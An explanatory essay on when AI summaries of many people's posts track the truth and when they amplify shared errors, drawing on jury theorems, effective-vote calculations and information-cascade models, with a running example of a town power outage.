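# When AI summaries of crowd opinion track the truth and when they amplify shared error

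## What an AI summary of crowd opinion does, and what it means for it to be right

An AI summary of crowd opinion is a short answer that an AI system composes from many people's statements, such as product reviews, social network posts, ratings or forecasts. The system is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write and answer questions. It is a kind of aggregator, which is any rule, person or system that turns many reports into one answer. People have long used other aggregators, including polls, jury votes, market prices and plain averages. An election official can explain how ballots become a result, but nobody wrote down the rule a language model follows, so researchers have to find out by experiment how it turns thousands of reviews into one paragraph.

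Suppose the power fails across a town at 8:10 one evening, and someone asks an AI system when it happened. In one case, a thousand residents each looked at a clock at home and posted the time. In another, a local news site wrongly reported 8:40, and a thousand people who read the report posted that time. The system has a thousand posts from real people in both cases, but only in the first do they come from a thousand separate observations.

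### From many posts to one answer

Error can enter at every step from the posts to the answer, starting with who posts. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model a society that consults an AI, with a weight for how strongly each person's beliefs figure in the AI's training data. The weights can be unequal because some groups write more, draw more engagement or have more of their lives in digital form, or because a platform deliberately sets them that way. In the town, people who came home late and found the house dark post late times, while people who sat through the whole outage with a flat phone battery post nothing, so the collected posts are skewed towards late times before any software processes them.

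The system then often reads only part of what it has collected. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes a method that sorts opinions by sentiment, topic and emotion, draws a small sample balanced across those categories, and gives only that sample to a language model. On Amazon reviews, Tripadvisor reviews and political posts on X, these samples covered the topics better than random ones and cut the amount of text by a factor of ten to a hundred. Balancing the sample does not protect against copying, however, because thirty posts chosen this way from readers of the news item would show a range of moods but still rely on one newsroom's reporting.

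Systems that answer questions on demand usually search first and then write from the results. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. According to *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a search over many sources can return outdated statements, near-duplicates and snippets that contradict each other. Retrieving more documents makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also that some of them conflict.

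Next the model weighs what it has found. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly downloadable models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people and places, each table with an invented source. The models tended to favour governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. When the researchers printed one social media user's table twice, the preference flipped, even though this added no new source. Paraphrase can have a similar effect. In GroupQA, a test cited in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), reworded documents behind a single argument could outweigh distinct support for another. The 13 models in the first study had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a system that reasons at length. Still, a notice from the power company giving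 8:10 might lose to many posts giving 8:40.

In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) point out that a summariser both decides what the collective view is and puts it into sentences. They worked with film reviews, where critics openly contradicted each other on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films. Their method separates the two jobs. Software extracts a list of verdicts from each review (plot good, pacing bad) and computes the overall description that disagrees least with all the reviews, before a language model writes it up. Some strong models, including GPT-5, did reasonably well when they handled both jobs together. Others did much worse, and their summaries reported a consensus where the critics had disagreed.

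Finally, the AI's answer may influence the people who wrote the posts. A resident whose kitchen clock showed 8:12 reads the AI's answer of 8:40, concludes that the clock is slow, and changes the post to 8:40. The next summary then includes a copy of the AI's earlier answer in place of the resident's own observation. This feedback loop runs continuously in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, where people adjust their beliefs to the AI's output and the AI trains on the adjusted beliefs.

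### Faithful to the crowd, or true

A reader might want an AI summary of crowd opinion to report fairly what people think, or to give the truth about the matter they are discussing. Research on summaries of single documents has already separated these two goals. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), trained readers checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles for material that the article did not support. They found it in more than 70% of the summaries, and when a summary added information from outside the article, that information was wrong over 90% of the time. In one of the exceptions, a system dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but unfaithful to the source, because the year appeared nowhere in the article.

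The distinction still applies, although the systems of 2020 are long out of date. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) refines the distinction with separate labels for sentences supported only by outside knowledge and sentences supported by neither the document nor outside knowledge.

With a crowd, the opposite failure matters more, where a summary repeats what people believe but states it as fact. "Most posts put the outage at 8:40" is a faithful summary of the second thousand posts, but "The power failed at 8:40" is false. The two sentences differ only by a few words of attribution, which a model can easily drop when asked for a short answer. A system that ignored the posts and took 8:10 from the power company's log would get the time right but wouldn't report what the town believed.

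*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures the first standard directly. Its researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten social and policy questions, had another 4,500 people rate AI-written summaries, and trained a small scoring model on those ratings to grade 18 language models. Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off, so the models made little use of the rest. In a further test on two of the questions, with 1,000 new opinions each, people who thought they held a minority view were represented less well than others. The gap reached 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question on tariffs and was about 0.02 for one on how AI changes life. Random groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48), so small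 differences between systems probably deserve little trust. The study did not test whether the opinions were correct, and a question like the one on tariffs has no agreed answer to check them against.

Some systems have a different aim. For example, Bakker and colleagues trained a model in 2022 to write statements that people with differing views would endorse. Neither faithfulness nor truth is the right test of such systems.

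An answer can be correct without tracking the truth. It tracks the truth when it is correct because of the facts and would have been different had the facts been different. If the power had failed at 8:20, the thousand household clocks would have shown it. The thousand copied posts would have changed only if the news site had noticed, so together they are only as reliable as that one site. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, looked for this problem in a working product, the Yuanbao search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. Of 256 answers that had already passed a correctness check, 85 relied on pages that traced back to too few original sources to count as independent support, and another 32 did not acknowledge the conflicting evidence they ran into. One good source can be enough to support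 an answer, so the 85 were not all lucky guesses, but they lacked the corroboration that their several citations seemed to offer.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

A thousand clocks are much better than one newsroom because averaging shrinks only the errors that differ from person to person. Each posted time is the true time, plus an error that everyone shares, plus an error peculiar to that person. The shared error stays in the average because every post contains it. The personal errors shrink because some clocks are fast and others are slow, so their errors largely cancel. If household clocks are typically ten minutes off in either direction, the average of a thousand is typically off by about twenty seconds. In the copied posts, the personal error is zero and the shared error is thirty minutes, so their average is 8:40 and adding a million more copies would not change it.

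Personal errors cancel only if they don't lean in one direction and are independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one person's error gives no clue to another's. (Independent witnesses will still mostly agree, because they are reporting the same event.) Acemoglu and colleagues assume errors of this kind, equally large for everyone, so they can treat the plain average of everyone's first impressions as the best that any aggregator could do. Condorcet's theorem, the classical result on majority votes, relies on a similar cancellation for questions with two possible answers.

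Errors are correlated when contributors tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Copying is the obvious cause, but any common cause can have this effect, such as a shared source, a misleading clue or the same training data. Suppose the town hall clock runs half an hour fast. When the lights go out, a hundred people in the square look up at it and post that the outage began at 8:40, without having read the news or each other's posts. All of them are honest eyewitnesses, but their hundred posts are no better evidence of the time than a single reading of the clock.

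In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett imagines one person who tells the sex of chickens by their head movements and millions of others who go by the strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When a chicken walks past, the one person calls it female and the millions call it male. Barnett argues that an outsider should consider the two answers equally likely, because exactly one method has failed on this bird and nothing suggests which. In statistical terms, the millions' effective number of votes is one, meaning that their votes together carry only as much information as one independent vote.

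A dependent report can still add evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that it never does as a general rule. Barnett uses an exam to illustrate a related objection by Jennifer Lackey. Chad copies Beth's answer, but if he first checked her working, or at least satisfied himself that she is good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. This fits Barnett's own test, which is whether someone who knew Beth's answer could have predicted Chad's with certainty. They could not have done so if Chad made a check that might have gone against her. So a resident who reposts 8:40 adds a little evidence if they first compare it with the oven clock, but none if they repost it unread.

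To tell these residents apart, an aggregator needs provenance, a record of where each report came from and what it derives from. The text of the posts will not always do. Had the town hall clock been right and the power really failed at 8:40, careful witnesses and idle copyists could have posted the very same words. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, makes the point with three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one case they have separately studied its accounts, its bank payments and its suppliers. In the other they have written three quite different arguments out of a single credit report. A claim about provenance is also easier to make than to verify, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes the weight that models give to a statement even when nothing in front of them authenticates it. Ludwig Wittgenstein's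 image for a check that checks nothing was someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that it tells the truth. (The subject there, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains, was memory and meaning, but the image fits the town exactly.)

Shared error also worsens calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. An aggregator that counts a thousand copies as a thousand observations will give 8:40 a probability near 100%. This overconfidence may do more harm than the wrong time, because it discourages people from checking. Bara measured the effect with language-model agents that extracted estimates from synthetic documents. With one report from one original source, the aggregator's ranges contained the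 true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports from that same source, treated as independent, they contained it 26.3% of the time. Raising the number of original sources while holding the number of reports fixed closed the gap.

### Two uses, and the evidence on them

People use such aggregators to inform the public, through products ranging from summaries of product reviews to the notes that AI writers now contribute to crowd fact-checking. Developers also use them to oversee other AI systems, for instance by having a panel of AI judges vote on whether a model's work is acceptable. In both uses, the opinions being combined may not be independent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* warns that three agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than three separate messages suggest. Such agents may all make the same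 error, and in oversight there may be no independent source to contradict them.

Given an assumption about how contributors' errors are related, theory can establish when adding contributors helps and when it stops helping, but it cannot determine how correlated the errors in a thousand posts actually are. Experiments can, within limits, because the experimenter knows the right answer and decides who copies whom. Schuster and colleagues used fictional people and places, adapted from an existing dataset, so that no model could rely on what it already knew, but this made the setting much tidier than the open web. Field records come from real questions and real sources, but truth and provenance are hardest to establish there. The audit by Zhao and colleagues covers only one company's assistant, and only answers that had already passed as correct.

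## Majority votes when errors are shared: what jury theorems prove

The oldest mathematical case for trusting a crowd is a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns questions with two possible answers, exactly one of them correct. The modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that they are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority than a smaller one (if both have an odd number of members, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

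Suppose that 101 residents of the town vote on whether the power failed before 8:30, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are. The probability of exactly h correct votes is

[101! / (h! (101 − h)!)] × 0.6^h × 0.4^(101 − h),

and adding this up for every h from 51 to 101 gives about 0.98. A rough check gives the same answer. The expected number of correct votes is 60.6 and the standard deviation is √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9, so the majority fails only when the count falls about two standard deviations short, which happens roughly 2% of the time. Smaller groups gain less: three such voters are right 64.8% of the time and eleven are right 75.3% of the time.

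Condorcet's result mostly holds even when voters differ in competence. Owen, Grofman and Feld showed in *Proving a distribution free generalization of Condorcet* that if voters are independent, the majority of a very large group is almost certainly right when average competence is above one half, and almost certainly wrong when it is below. Small groups can be exceptions. In one of their examples, five voters with competences of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0 average only 0.48, but their majority is right 50.4% of the time, because that is how often the first three are all right. When competence is unequal, adding voters also doesn't always help. If someone who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79.2% of the time.

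The result also extends to questions with more than two answers. As the number of voters grows, the most popular answer becomes almost certain to be correct if each voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, so a 40% chance of choosing correctly can be enough. The independence assumption is much harder to relax.

### Questions that mislead most voters

A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it does not make the votes independent in the sense the theorem needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that remain, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and conditions such as heat or noise that impair everyone's judgment.

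Suppose the town votes on many questions, and the local news site has misreported the facts on 20% of them. On a misreported question each resident has a 0.3 chance of being right, and on the others a 0.675 chance. Once the question is fixed, the residents vote independently. The average resident is right with probability

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.675 = 0.06 + 0.54 = 0.60,

exactly as before. On a misreported question, though, only about 30% of a huge crowd votes correctly, so the majority is practically always wrong. On any other question about 67.5% vote correctly and the majority is practically always right. The crowd's accuracy is therefore

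0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80.

A group of 101 has already reached this level, and adding a million residents would not raise it.

In a neighbouring town the news site misleads people on 60% of the questions, but less strongly. Residents there have a 0.45 chance of being right on the misleading questions and 0.825 on the rest. The average resident is again right with probability

0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.825 = 0.27 + 0.33 = 0.60,

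but a huge crowd is right only on the questions that do not mislead, so its accuracy is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.

This crowd does worse than any one of its members. Someone who tested only groups of three and five would conclude that adding voters helps, because three residents are right 62.3% of the time and five are right 62.8% of the time. Accuracy then declines as the group grows. Groups of 19 or more do worse than a single resident, and a group of 101 is right about 49% of the time.

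Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, study interchangeable voters, meaning voters who could swap places without changing any of the probabilities. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, an unlimited supply of such voters behaves as if chance first picked one probability of being right for the question and each voter then answered independently with that probability. Peleg and Zamir prove that the majority approaches certainty of being right if and only if this probability is always above one half. If voters had a 0.55 chance of being right on half the questions and 0.65 on the other half, their votes would be correlated, but a huge crowd would still almost certainly get each question right, because there would be no questions that most people tend to get wrong.

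Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, argues that these two assumptions are almost never justified together. Votes are independent once the question and all their common causes are fixed, but voters may then be more likely to be wrong. Jurors may be right in most trials, for example, but most of them will be wrong in a trial where the innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Holding more common causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that voters do better than a coin toss on every question. Averaging over many trials makes competence plausible again, but also makes the votes correlated again.

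Their own theorem still assumes that votes are independent on each specific problem, but it weakens the assumption about competence. Voters may do badly on some problems, as long as a competence of 0.7 is at least as common as 0.3, 0.55 at least as common as 0.45, and so on for every such pair. Larger groups then do better, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling equal to the share of problems on which competence is above 0.5 plus half the share on which it is exactly 0.5. If residents of the first town had a 0.325 chance of being right on the misreported questions, instead of 0.3, the town would meet this condition and its ceiling would be 80%. At 0.3 it fails the condition, because no questions have a competence of 0.7, but larger groups still do better, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The neighbouring town falls far short of the condition, because competence is 0.45 on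 most questions and 0.55 on none.

### Jurors who share one body of evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, use a courtroom to explain the ceiling on majority accuracy. Condorcet's reasoning might apply if each new juror brought an independent clue, but real jurors all see the same witnesses and exhibits. In the model, the facts of the case influence the votes only through this shared evidence. Each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would, but even the ideal observer goes wrong when the evidence is misleading, for example when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

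Dietrich and List show that votes based on the same evidence are not independent, even when one knows the truth. If you know that the defendant is guilty and hear that the first ten jurors voted to acquit, you will suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit as well. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, because adding jurors corrects for individual misreadings but not for misleading evidence. Suppose this probability is 90% and each juror reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time. One juror is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a very large jury is right with probability 0.90.

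The same structure limits how much confidence a unanimous verdict deserves. Dietrich and List prove that it may be impossible to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, however many jurors agree. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and all twelve jurors vote to convict. If the jurors were independent and each right 74% of the time, the odds of guilt would be (0.74/0.26)^12, or more than 280,000 to 1. If they share evidence that misleads 10% of the time, the odds are about 9 to 1. An AI system that summarises a thousand comments on one news article is in much the same position as this jury, because the comments add readings of the article but few new facts.

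### Contagion and opinion leaders

*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) reviews other models, in which voters influence each other. Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority still approaches certainty if the average covariance between voters, which measures how far their errors tend to go together, is small enough. Berg, and Ladha in later work, modelled contagious opinion with coloured balls in an urn. Suppose the urn starts with six white balls, which stand for correct votes, and four black ones. Each voter draws a ball and returns it along with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely in later draws. Every voter is still right 60% of the time. After many draws, white is the majority colour in about 75% of runs, so the majority is right more often than a single voter but never approaches certainty. If voters don't return the balls, each correct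 draw makes the next slightly less likely, and Berg and Ladha found that the majority then does approach certainty.

In 1989, Boland and co-authors studied a model of voting with an opinion leader. Everyone first forms an independent judgement that is right with probability p. Then each of the others, independently, drops that judgement with some fixed probability and adopts the leader's. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that the probability of a correct majority still approaches 1 as the group grows if and only if the probability of following is below 1 − 1/(2p). When the leader is wrong, only voters who did not follow can be right, so a large crowd is reliably right only if more than half of all voters both keep their own judgement and have it right. With p = 0.6, the limit is one sixth. If voters follow the leader 20% of the time, only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of them are right when the leader is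 wrong. The majority of a very large crowd is then right only when the leader is, 60% of the time, even though most voters kept their own judgement. The limit rises with voters' competence, from below 2% at p = 0.51 to 44% at p = 0.9.

### The effective number of votes

One formula summarises much of this. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that a vote has variance p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation, across questions, between the scores of any two voters, so that their covariance is r p(1 − p). Among k voters there are k variances and k(k − 1) covariances to add up, and the share of correct votes has variance

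[k p(1 − p) + k(k − 1) r p(1 − p)] / k² = p(1 − p) [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

For m independent voters the variance is p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

The formula gives m = k when r = 0 and m = 1 when r = 1, where everyone copies the same answer. As k grows, m approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1, 101 voters are equivalent to 9.2 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under ten.

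The formula is exact for the variance of the share of correct votes when all voters are equally competent and every pair has the same correlation. It is also exact for the average of numerical estimates that are equally variable and equally correlated. If the correlations differ between pairs, r can be their average. But the formula is only a guide to how often the majority is right, which is the question that matters most. Voters in all the crowds below are right 60% of the time. For the two towns, r is the variance of competence across questions divided by 0.24. For the first town, this is (0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.675² − 0.6²) / 0.24 = 0.094.

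| Crowd | Correlation r | Ceiling 1/r | Accuracy of that many independent voters | True accuracy of a huge crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence 0.55 on half the questions, 0.65 on half | 0.010 | 96 | 98% | 100% |
| Opinion leader, followed 20% of the time | 0.040 | 25 | 85% | 60% |
| Urn with six white and four black balls | 0.091 | 11 | 75% | 75% |
| Town misled on 20% of questions | 0.094 | 10.7 | 75% | 80% |
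| Town misled on 60% of questions | 0.141 | 7.1 | 71% | 40% |

The formula is almost perfect for the urn but far off for the neighbouring town. The crowd with a leader has less than half the urn's correlation and still does much worse. A majority vote's accuracy depends on how often the share of correct votes falls below one half, which can differ greatly between two crowds with the same average and variance.

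Some firm conclusions do follow from the average and the correlation. Peleg and Zamir derive a guarantee from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its mean. In terms of the effective number of votes, m, the majority is wrong at most p(1 − p) / [m(p − ½)²] of the time. For p = 0.6 this bound is 24/m, which is useless for ten effective votes but limits the error to 10% for 240. They also prove that too much correlation keeps the majority from approaching certainty. If the average voter is right 60% of the time and the majority is always right, the share of correct votes never drops below one half. That share varies most when it is 50% on four fifths of the questions and 100% on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.04 and a correlation of one sixth. So if the average correlation stays above one sixth as a crowd with 60% average accuracy grows, its majority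 cannot approach certainty, whatever the source of the dependence. Below one sixth, the majority may or may not approach certainty. In the crowd with the opinion leader, where the correlation is 0.04, it does not.

### Many small circles or one large source

The ceiling of 1/r applies when the average correlation stays the same as the crowd grows. Pivato proves that if the average covariance instead shrinks to zero, the crowd's answer approaches the truth, as long as each person's expected vote favors the correct answer and individual votes do not become too erratic. The result covers majority and plurality votes, medians, averages and several other rules.

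Covariance shrinks in this way when people share errors only with those near them. If 11,000 people form separate circles of eleven friends, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each circle and none between circles, each person is correlated with ten others. The term (k − 1)r in the formula is then 10 × 0.5 = 5, and the effective number of votes is 11,000/6, or about 1,833. Doubling the number of circles doubles the effective number. If the same 11,000 people were instead all correlated at 0.1, through a page that everyone reads, the effective number would be less than ten. Strong dependence among friends can therefore reduce the effective number of votes much less than weak dependence on a source that everyone shares.

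Pivato extends the argument to social networks. If people share errors only with their direct contacts, the theorem holds as long as the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. Many networks with a few extremely well-connected members meet this condition. A network in which any two people have the same fixed chance of being linked does not, because each person's number of contacts grows in proportion to the population. Pivato notes that real social networks seldom look like that. The result does not cover errors from a common source outside the network, such as a news report that reaches everyone.

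When errors are correlated, adding a few members to a small group can make its majority vote less accurate. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, assume equally competent jurors, the same correlation between every pair, and no further dependence among three or more. Their formula implies that three such jurors beat one only if the correlation is below one third. If each juror is right 60% of the time and the correlation is 0.2, a majority of three is right 61.9% of the time, five 61.3%, seven 59.4% and nine 56.6%, so juries of seven and nine do worse than a single juror.

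Kaniovski and Zaigraev then let the jurors learn over time, while growing agreement among them weakens their individual judgement. In the baseline case, where the best attainable competence is 0.8, a person who learns alone ends up right 80% of the time. Juries of three, five and seven end up right about 63%, 78% and 86% of the time. Accuracy therefore drops in a small jury but eventually recovers as the jury grows. This recovery is partly a result of how the model is set up. Its probabilities are only consistent if the correlation is low in large juries, so they cap it at 1/(n − 1) for a jury of n. They therefore recommend the model for committees and not for electorates. No such cap applies to the correlation among thousands of people who rely on one faulty report.

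### Dependence that does no harm, or some good

Negative correlation helps a majority because when one voter is wrong, another tends to be right. Suppose three people take turns at being wrong, so that exactly one of them errs on each question. Each is right two thirds of the time, and their majority is always right. A majority of three independent voters with the same competence would be right only 74% of the time. Peleg and Zamir show that the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows if the covariances between voters add up to zero or less, provided that average competence does not fall towards one half too quickly. Pivato suggests that diverse ways of thinking, a free press and opposing lawyers in court can all produce this kind of balance. But when two camps tend to make opposite errors, the members of each camp may strongly share theirs, and Pivato acknowledges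 that the correlation within camps might outweigh the opposition between them.

Positive correlation can be harmless too. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, construct a large family of positively correlated crowds in which the probability that the majority is right still approaches 1. They combine a group that is always right with one whose members may all err together, and keep the reliable group just over half of the crowd. The example is artificial, but it shows that shared errors do not make the majority wrong as long as the people who share them are a minority.

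Copying a leader can make a majority vote more accurate if the leader knows more than the rest. Three independent people who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority 64.8% of the time. If they all copy someone who is right 90% of the time, they are right 90% of the time. In groups of more than about forty, an independent majority is more accurate than the leader, and with 101 people it is right 98% of the time. Estlund showed in 1994 that opinion leaders can improve majority votes under certain conditions. Kaniovski and Zaigraev cite a 2024 model by Mulligan in which a leader's influence makes voters both more competent and more dependent, and in which unlimited influence is never best.

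Discussion involves a similar trade-off. When people pool their sources, their votes have more common causes and so are less independent, but they also tend to judge better. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that their theorem favours discussion on balance. It already assumes common causes, so sharing evidence does not violate its premises, and anything that makes voters right on more problems raises the ceiling on the majority's accuracy. Discussion can also spread misleading evidence, which lowers that ceiling.

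An aggregator also does not have to count every vote equally. If voters are independent and their competence is known, the best rule gives more weight to better voters and negative weight to those who are usually wrong. Ignoring bad votes can also be enough. In an example from Peleg and Zamir, a minority of jurors receive signals that are usually right and the majority receive signals that are always wrong. The jury fails if everyone follows their signal, but if the misinformed majority toss coins instead, their votes roughly cancel and the informed minority decides the outcome. This works only if someone can tell which jurors are misinformed.

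### Whether a real crowd meets the conditions

None of these theorems can establish how often a particular crowd faces misleading questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann find it plausible that people are right more often than wrong across a wide range of problems. That may be true of all the questions people could vote on, but less true of those they put to a crowd or an AI system, if they mostly ask about what confuses them.

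The wording of a question also affects how often voters answer it correctly. Most residents might correctly agree that the power failed before 8:30 but reject the claim that it failed at exactly 8:10, even if it did, because any exact time seems unlikely. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss this problem, raised by the philosopher David Estlund, and accept that voters can easily do worse than a coin toss when a very specific claim is true. A system that turns loose comments into yes-or-no claims sets how specific each claim is, and so affects how competent its voters are.

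The size of a majority is also an unreliable guide to whether it is right. In the first town, a huge crowd splits about 70 to 30 when the majority is wrong and 67.5 to 32.5 when it is right, so the larger majority is the mistaken one. In the neighbouring town, it splits 55 to 45 when the majority is wrong and 82.5 to 17.5 when it is right. Anyone who knew these patterns could work out the correct answer from every vote. In the neighbouring town, they would side with the minority whenever the result was close. Someone who did not know the patterns and trusted larger majorities more would do well in the neighbouring town and badly in the first.

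Dietrich and Spiekermann reply to the objection that nobody knows voters' exact competence by saying that their theorem requires only inequalities, such as that problems with a competence of 0.55 are at least as common as those with 0.45. But the neighbouring town fails this inequality, even though its average resident is right as often as the first town's. To tell the two towns apart, an investigator would need many past questions with known answers, a record of how the crowd voted on each, and some reason to think that the next question resembles them.

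## How copying earlier opinions hides evidence: models of cascades and networks

Jury theorems take the dependence between voters as given. In the town, much of that dependence would arise because residents read earlier posts before writing their own. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed that learning from earlier choices can hide most of a crowd's evidence, even when everybody reasons correctly and wants only to be right. Their models produce information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

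### How a crowd locks onto an answer

Suppose residents say, one after another, whether the power failed before 8:30. At the start, yes and no are equally likely. Each resident has privately glanced at a kitchen clock, which gives the right answer 70% of the time, and the clocks' errors are independent. Everyone knows the earlier answers but not what those residents' clocks showed. If the evidence is evenly balanced, residents go by their own clock.

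The first resident has no other evidence, so they post their clock's reading. The second resident can infer that reading from the post. If their own clock agrees, they post the same answer. If it disagrees, the two readings cancel out and they post their own. In both cases, the second post also reveals what that resident's clock shows.

Suppose the first two residents both posted no, and the third resident's clock indicates yes. That makes two pieces of evidence for no and one for yes, so the odds favour no by 7 to 3, and the third resident posts no. A resident whose clock indicated no would have posted the same thing, so this post gives later readers no information. The fourth resident knows that and is in the same position as the third, as is everyone afterwards. If the first two posts differ, they cancel out, and the third resident decides as though nobody had posted.

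Suppose the true answer is yes. The first two clocks are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. A wrong cascade can start with the first pair, or with the second pair if the first one split, and so on. Its total probability is

0.09 + 0.42 × 0.09 + 0.42² × 0.09 + … = 0.09 / (1 − 0.42) = 0.09/0.58 ≈ 0.155.

So the crowd settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time and the right one about 84% of the time. After ten posts, the chance that no cascade has started is only 1.3%, so later residents' posts add almost no information. A secret majority vote among five people would be about as accurate, at 83.7%, and one among 101 people would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

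The chance of a wrong cascade depends heavily on what undecided people do. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that they toss a coin, which raises the chance to about 25%, because a coin toss can replace the second resident's evidence. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which adds AI signals to the model, assumes that undecided people side with the earlier answers. Without an AI signal, everyone then copies the first resident, and the crowd is wrong 30% of the time.

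In Banerjee's best-known example, a hundred diners choose in turn between two restaurants, and everyone starts out knowing that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence for B, but the one whose evidence favours A chooses first. The second diner's evidence cancels the first's, so the second diner goes to A because of its slight initial advantage. The second diner would have chosen A with either kind of evidence, so the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position, and all hundred eat at A. If the second diner had followed their own evidence, the remaining 98 would have gone to B. Banerjee calls this harm to others a herd externality.

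### What a later reader can learn from the record

Only the posts made before a cascade carry private evidence. In the worked case, more than four cascades in five have started by the fourth post. Any earlier pairs of posts that disagreed cancel out, so the crowd's agreement always provides only as much evidence as two agreeing clocks. The odds that the crowd is right are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, whether ten people agree or ten thousand. A reader who treated ten agreeing posts as ten independent clocks would put the odds at almost 4,800 to 1.

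The size of the majority is equally uninformative. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, note that a diner who understands that people are herding is no more convinced by 98 out of 100 people choosing restaurant A than by four out of six. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that in their model people need to know only the difference between the two totals, not the whole history, so a running count of yes and no votes on a website could sustain a cascade.

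The residents still have the evidence that is missing from their posts. If a thousand residents have settled on the wrong answer, about 700 of them own a clock that contradicts it. Someone who asked them what their clocks showed, instead of what they believed, would find the right answer almost at once.

Banerjee's main model covers questions with a great many possible answers, such as the exact minute of the failure. Some people have evidence and others have none. People without evidence copy someone who seems to have it, and once two people have given the same answer, even most people with evidence of their own join them. If a share a of the population has evidence and that evidence is right with probability b, the chance that nobody ever gives the correct answer is

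(1 − a)(1 − b) / [1 − a(1 − b)],

however large the population. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, this is about 18%. Without copying, somebody in a large crowd would almost certainly have got it right. Copying also spoils what would have been an excellent clue. Two witnesses who separately name the same minute are probably both right, since there are so many wrong minutes to choose from, but the match means much less if one of them has read the other's post.

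### What prevents or breaks a cascade

If residents posted photographs of their clocks, later residents could see the third resident's clock even when that resident sided with the first two. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare crowds whose members see each other's evidence with crowds whose members see only each other's choices. The two behave identically until a cascade begins. After that, a long enough run of contrary evidence can still change the first crowd's choice, but the second crowd keeps making the same choice unless there is outside intervention.

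A precise statement of confidence can reveal a resident's evidence, as a photograph can. Suppose the first two residents say no and the third, whose clock points to yes, reports being 70% sure of no. The second resident was already 84% sure, so readers can tell from the drop that the third resident's clock pointed to yes. Yes-or-no buttons are too coarse to show this, because the third resident would still press no. Banerjee observes that herding does not occur when choices fully reveal the information behind them, and Lee proved a general result of this kind in 1993.

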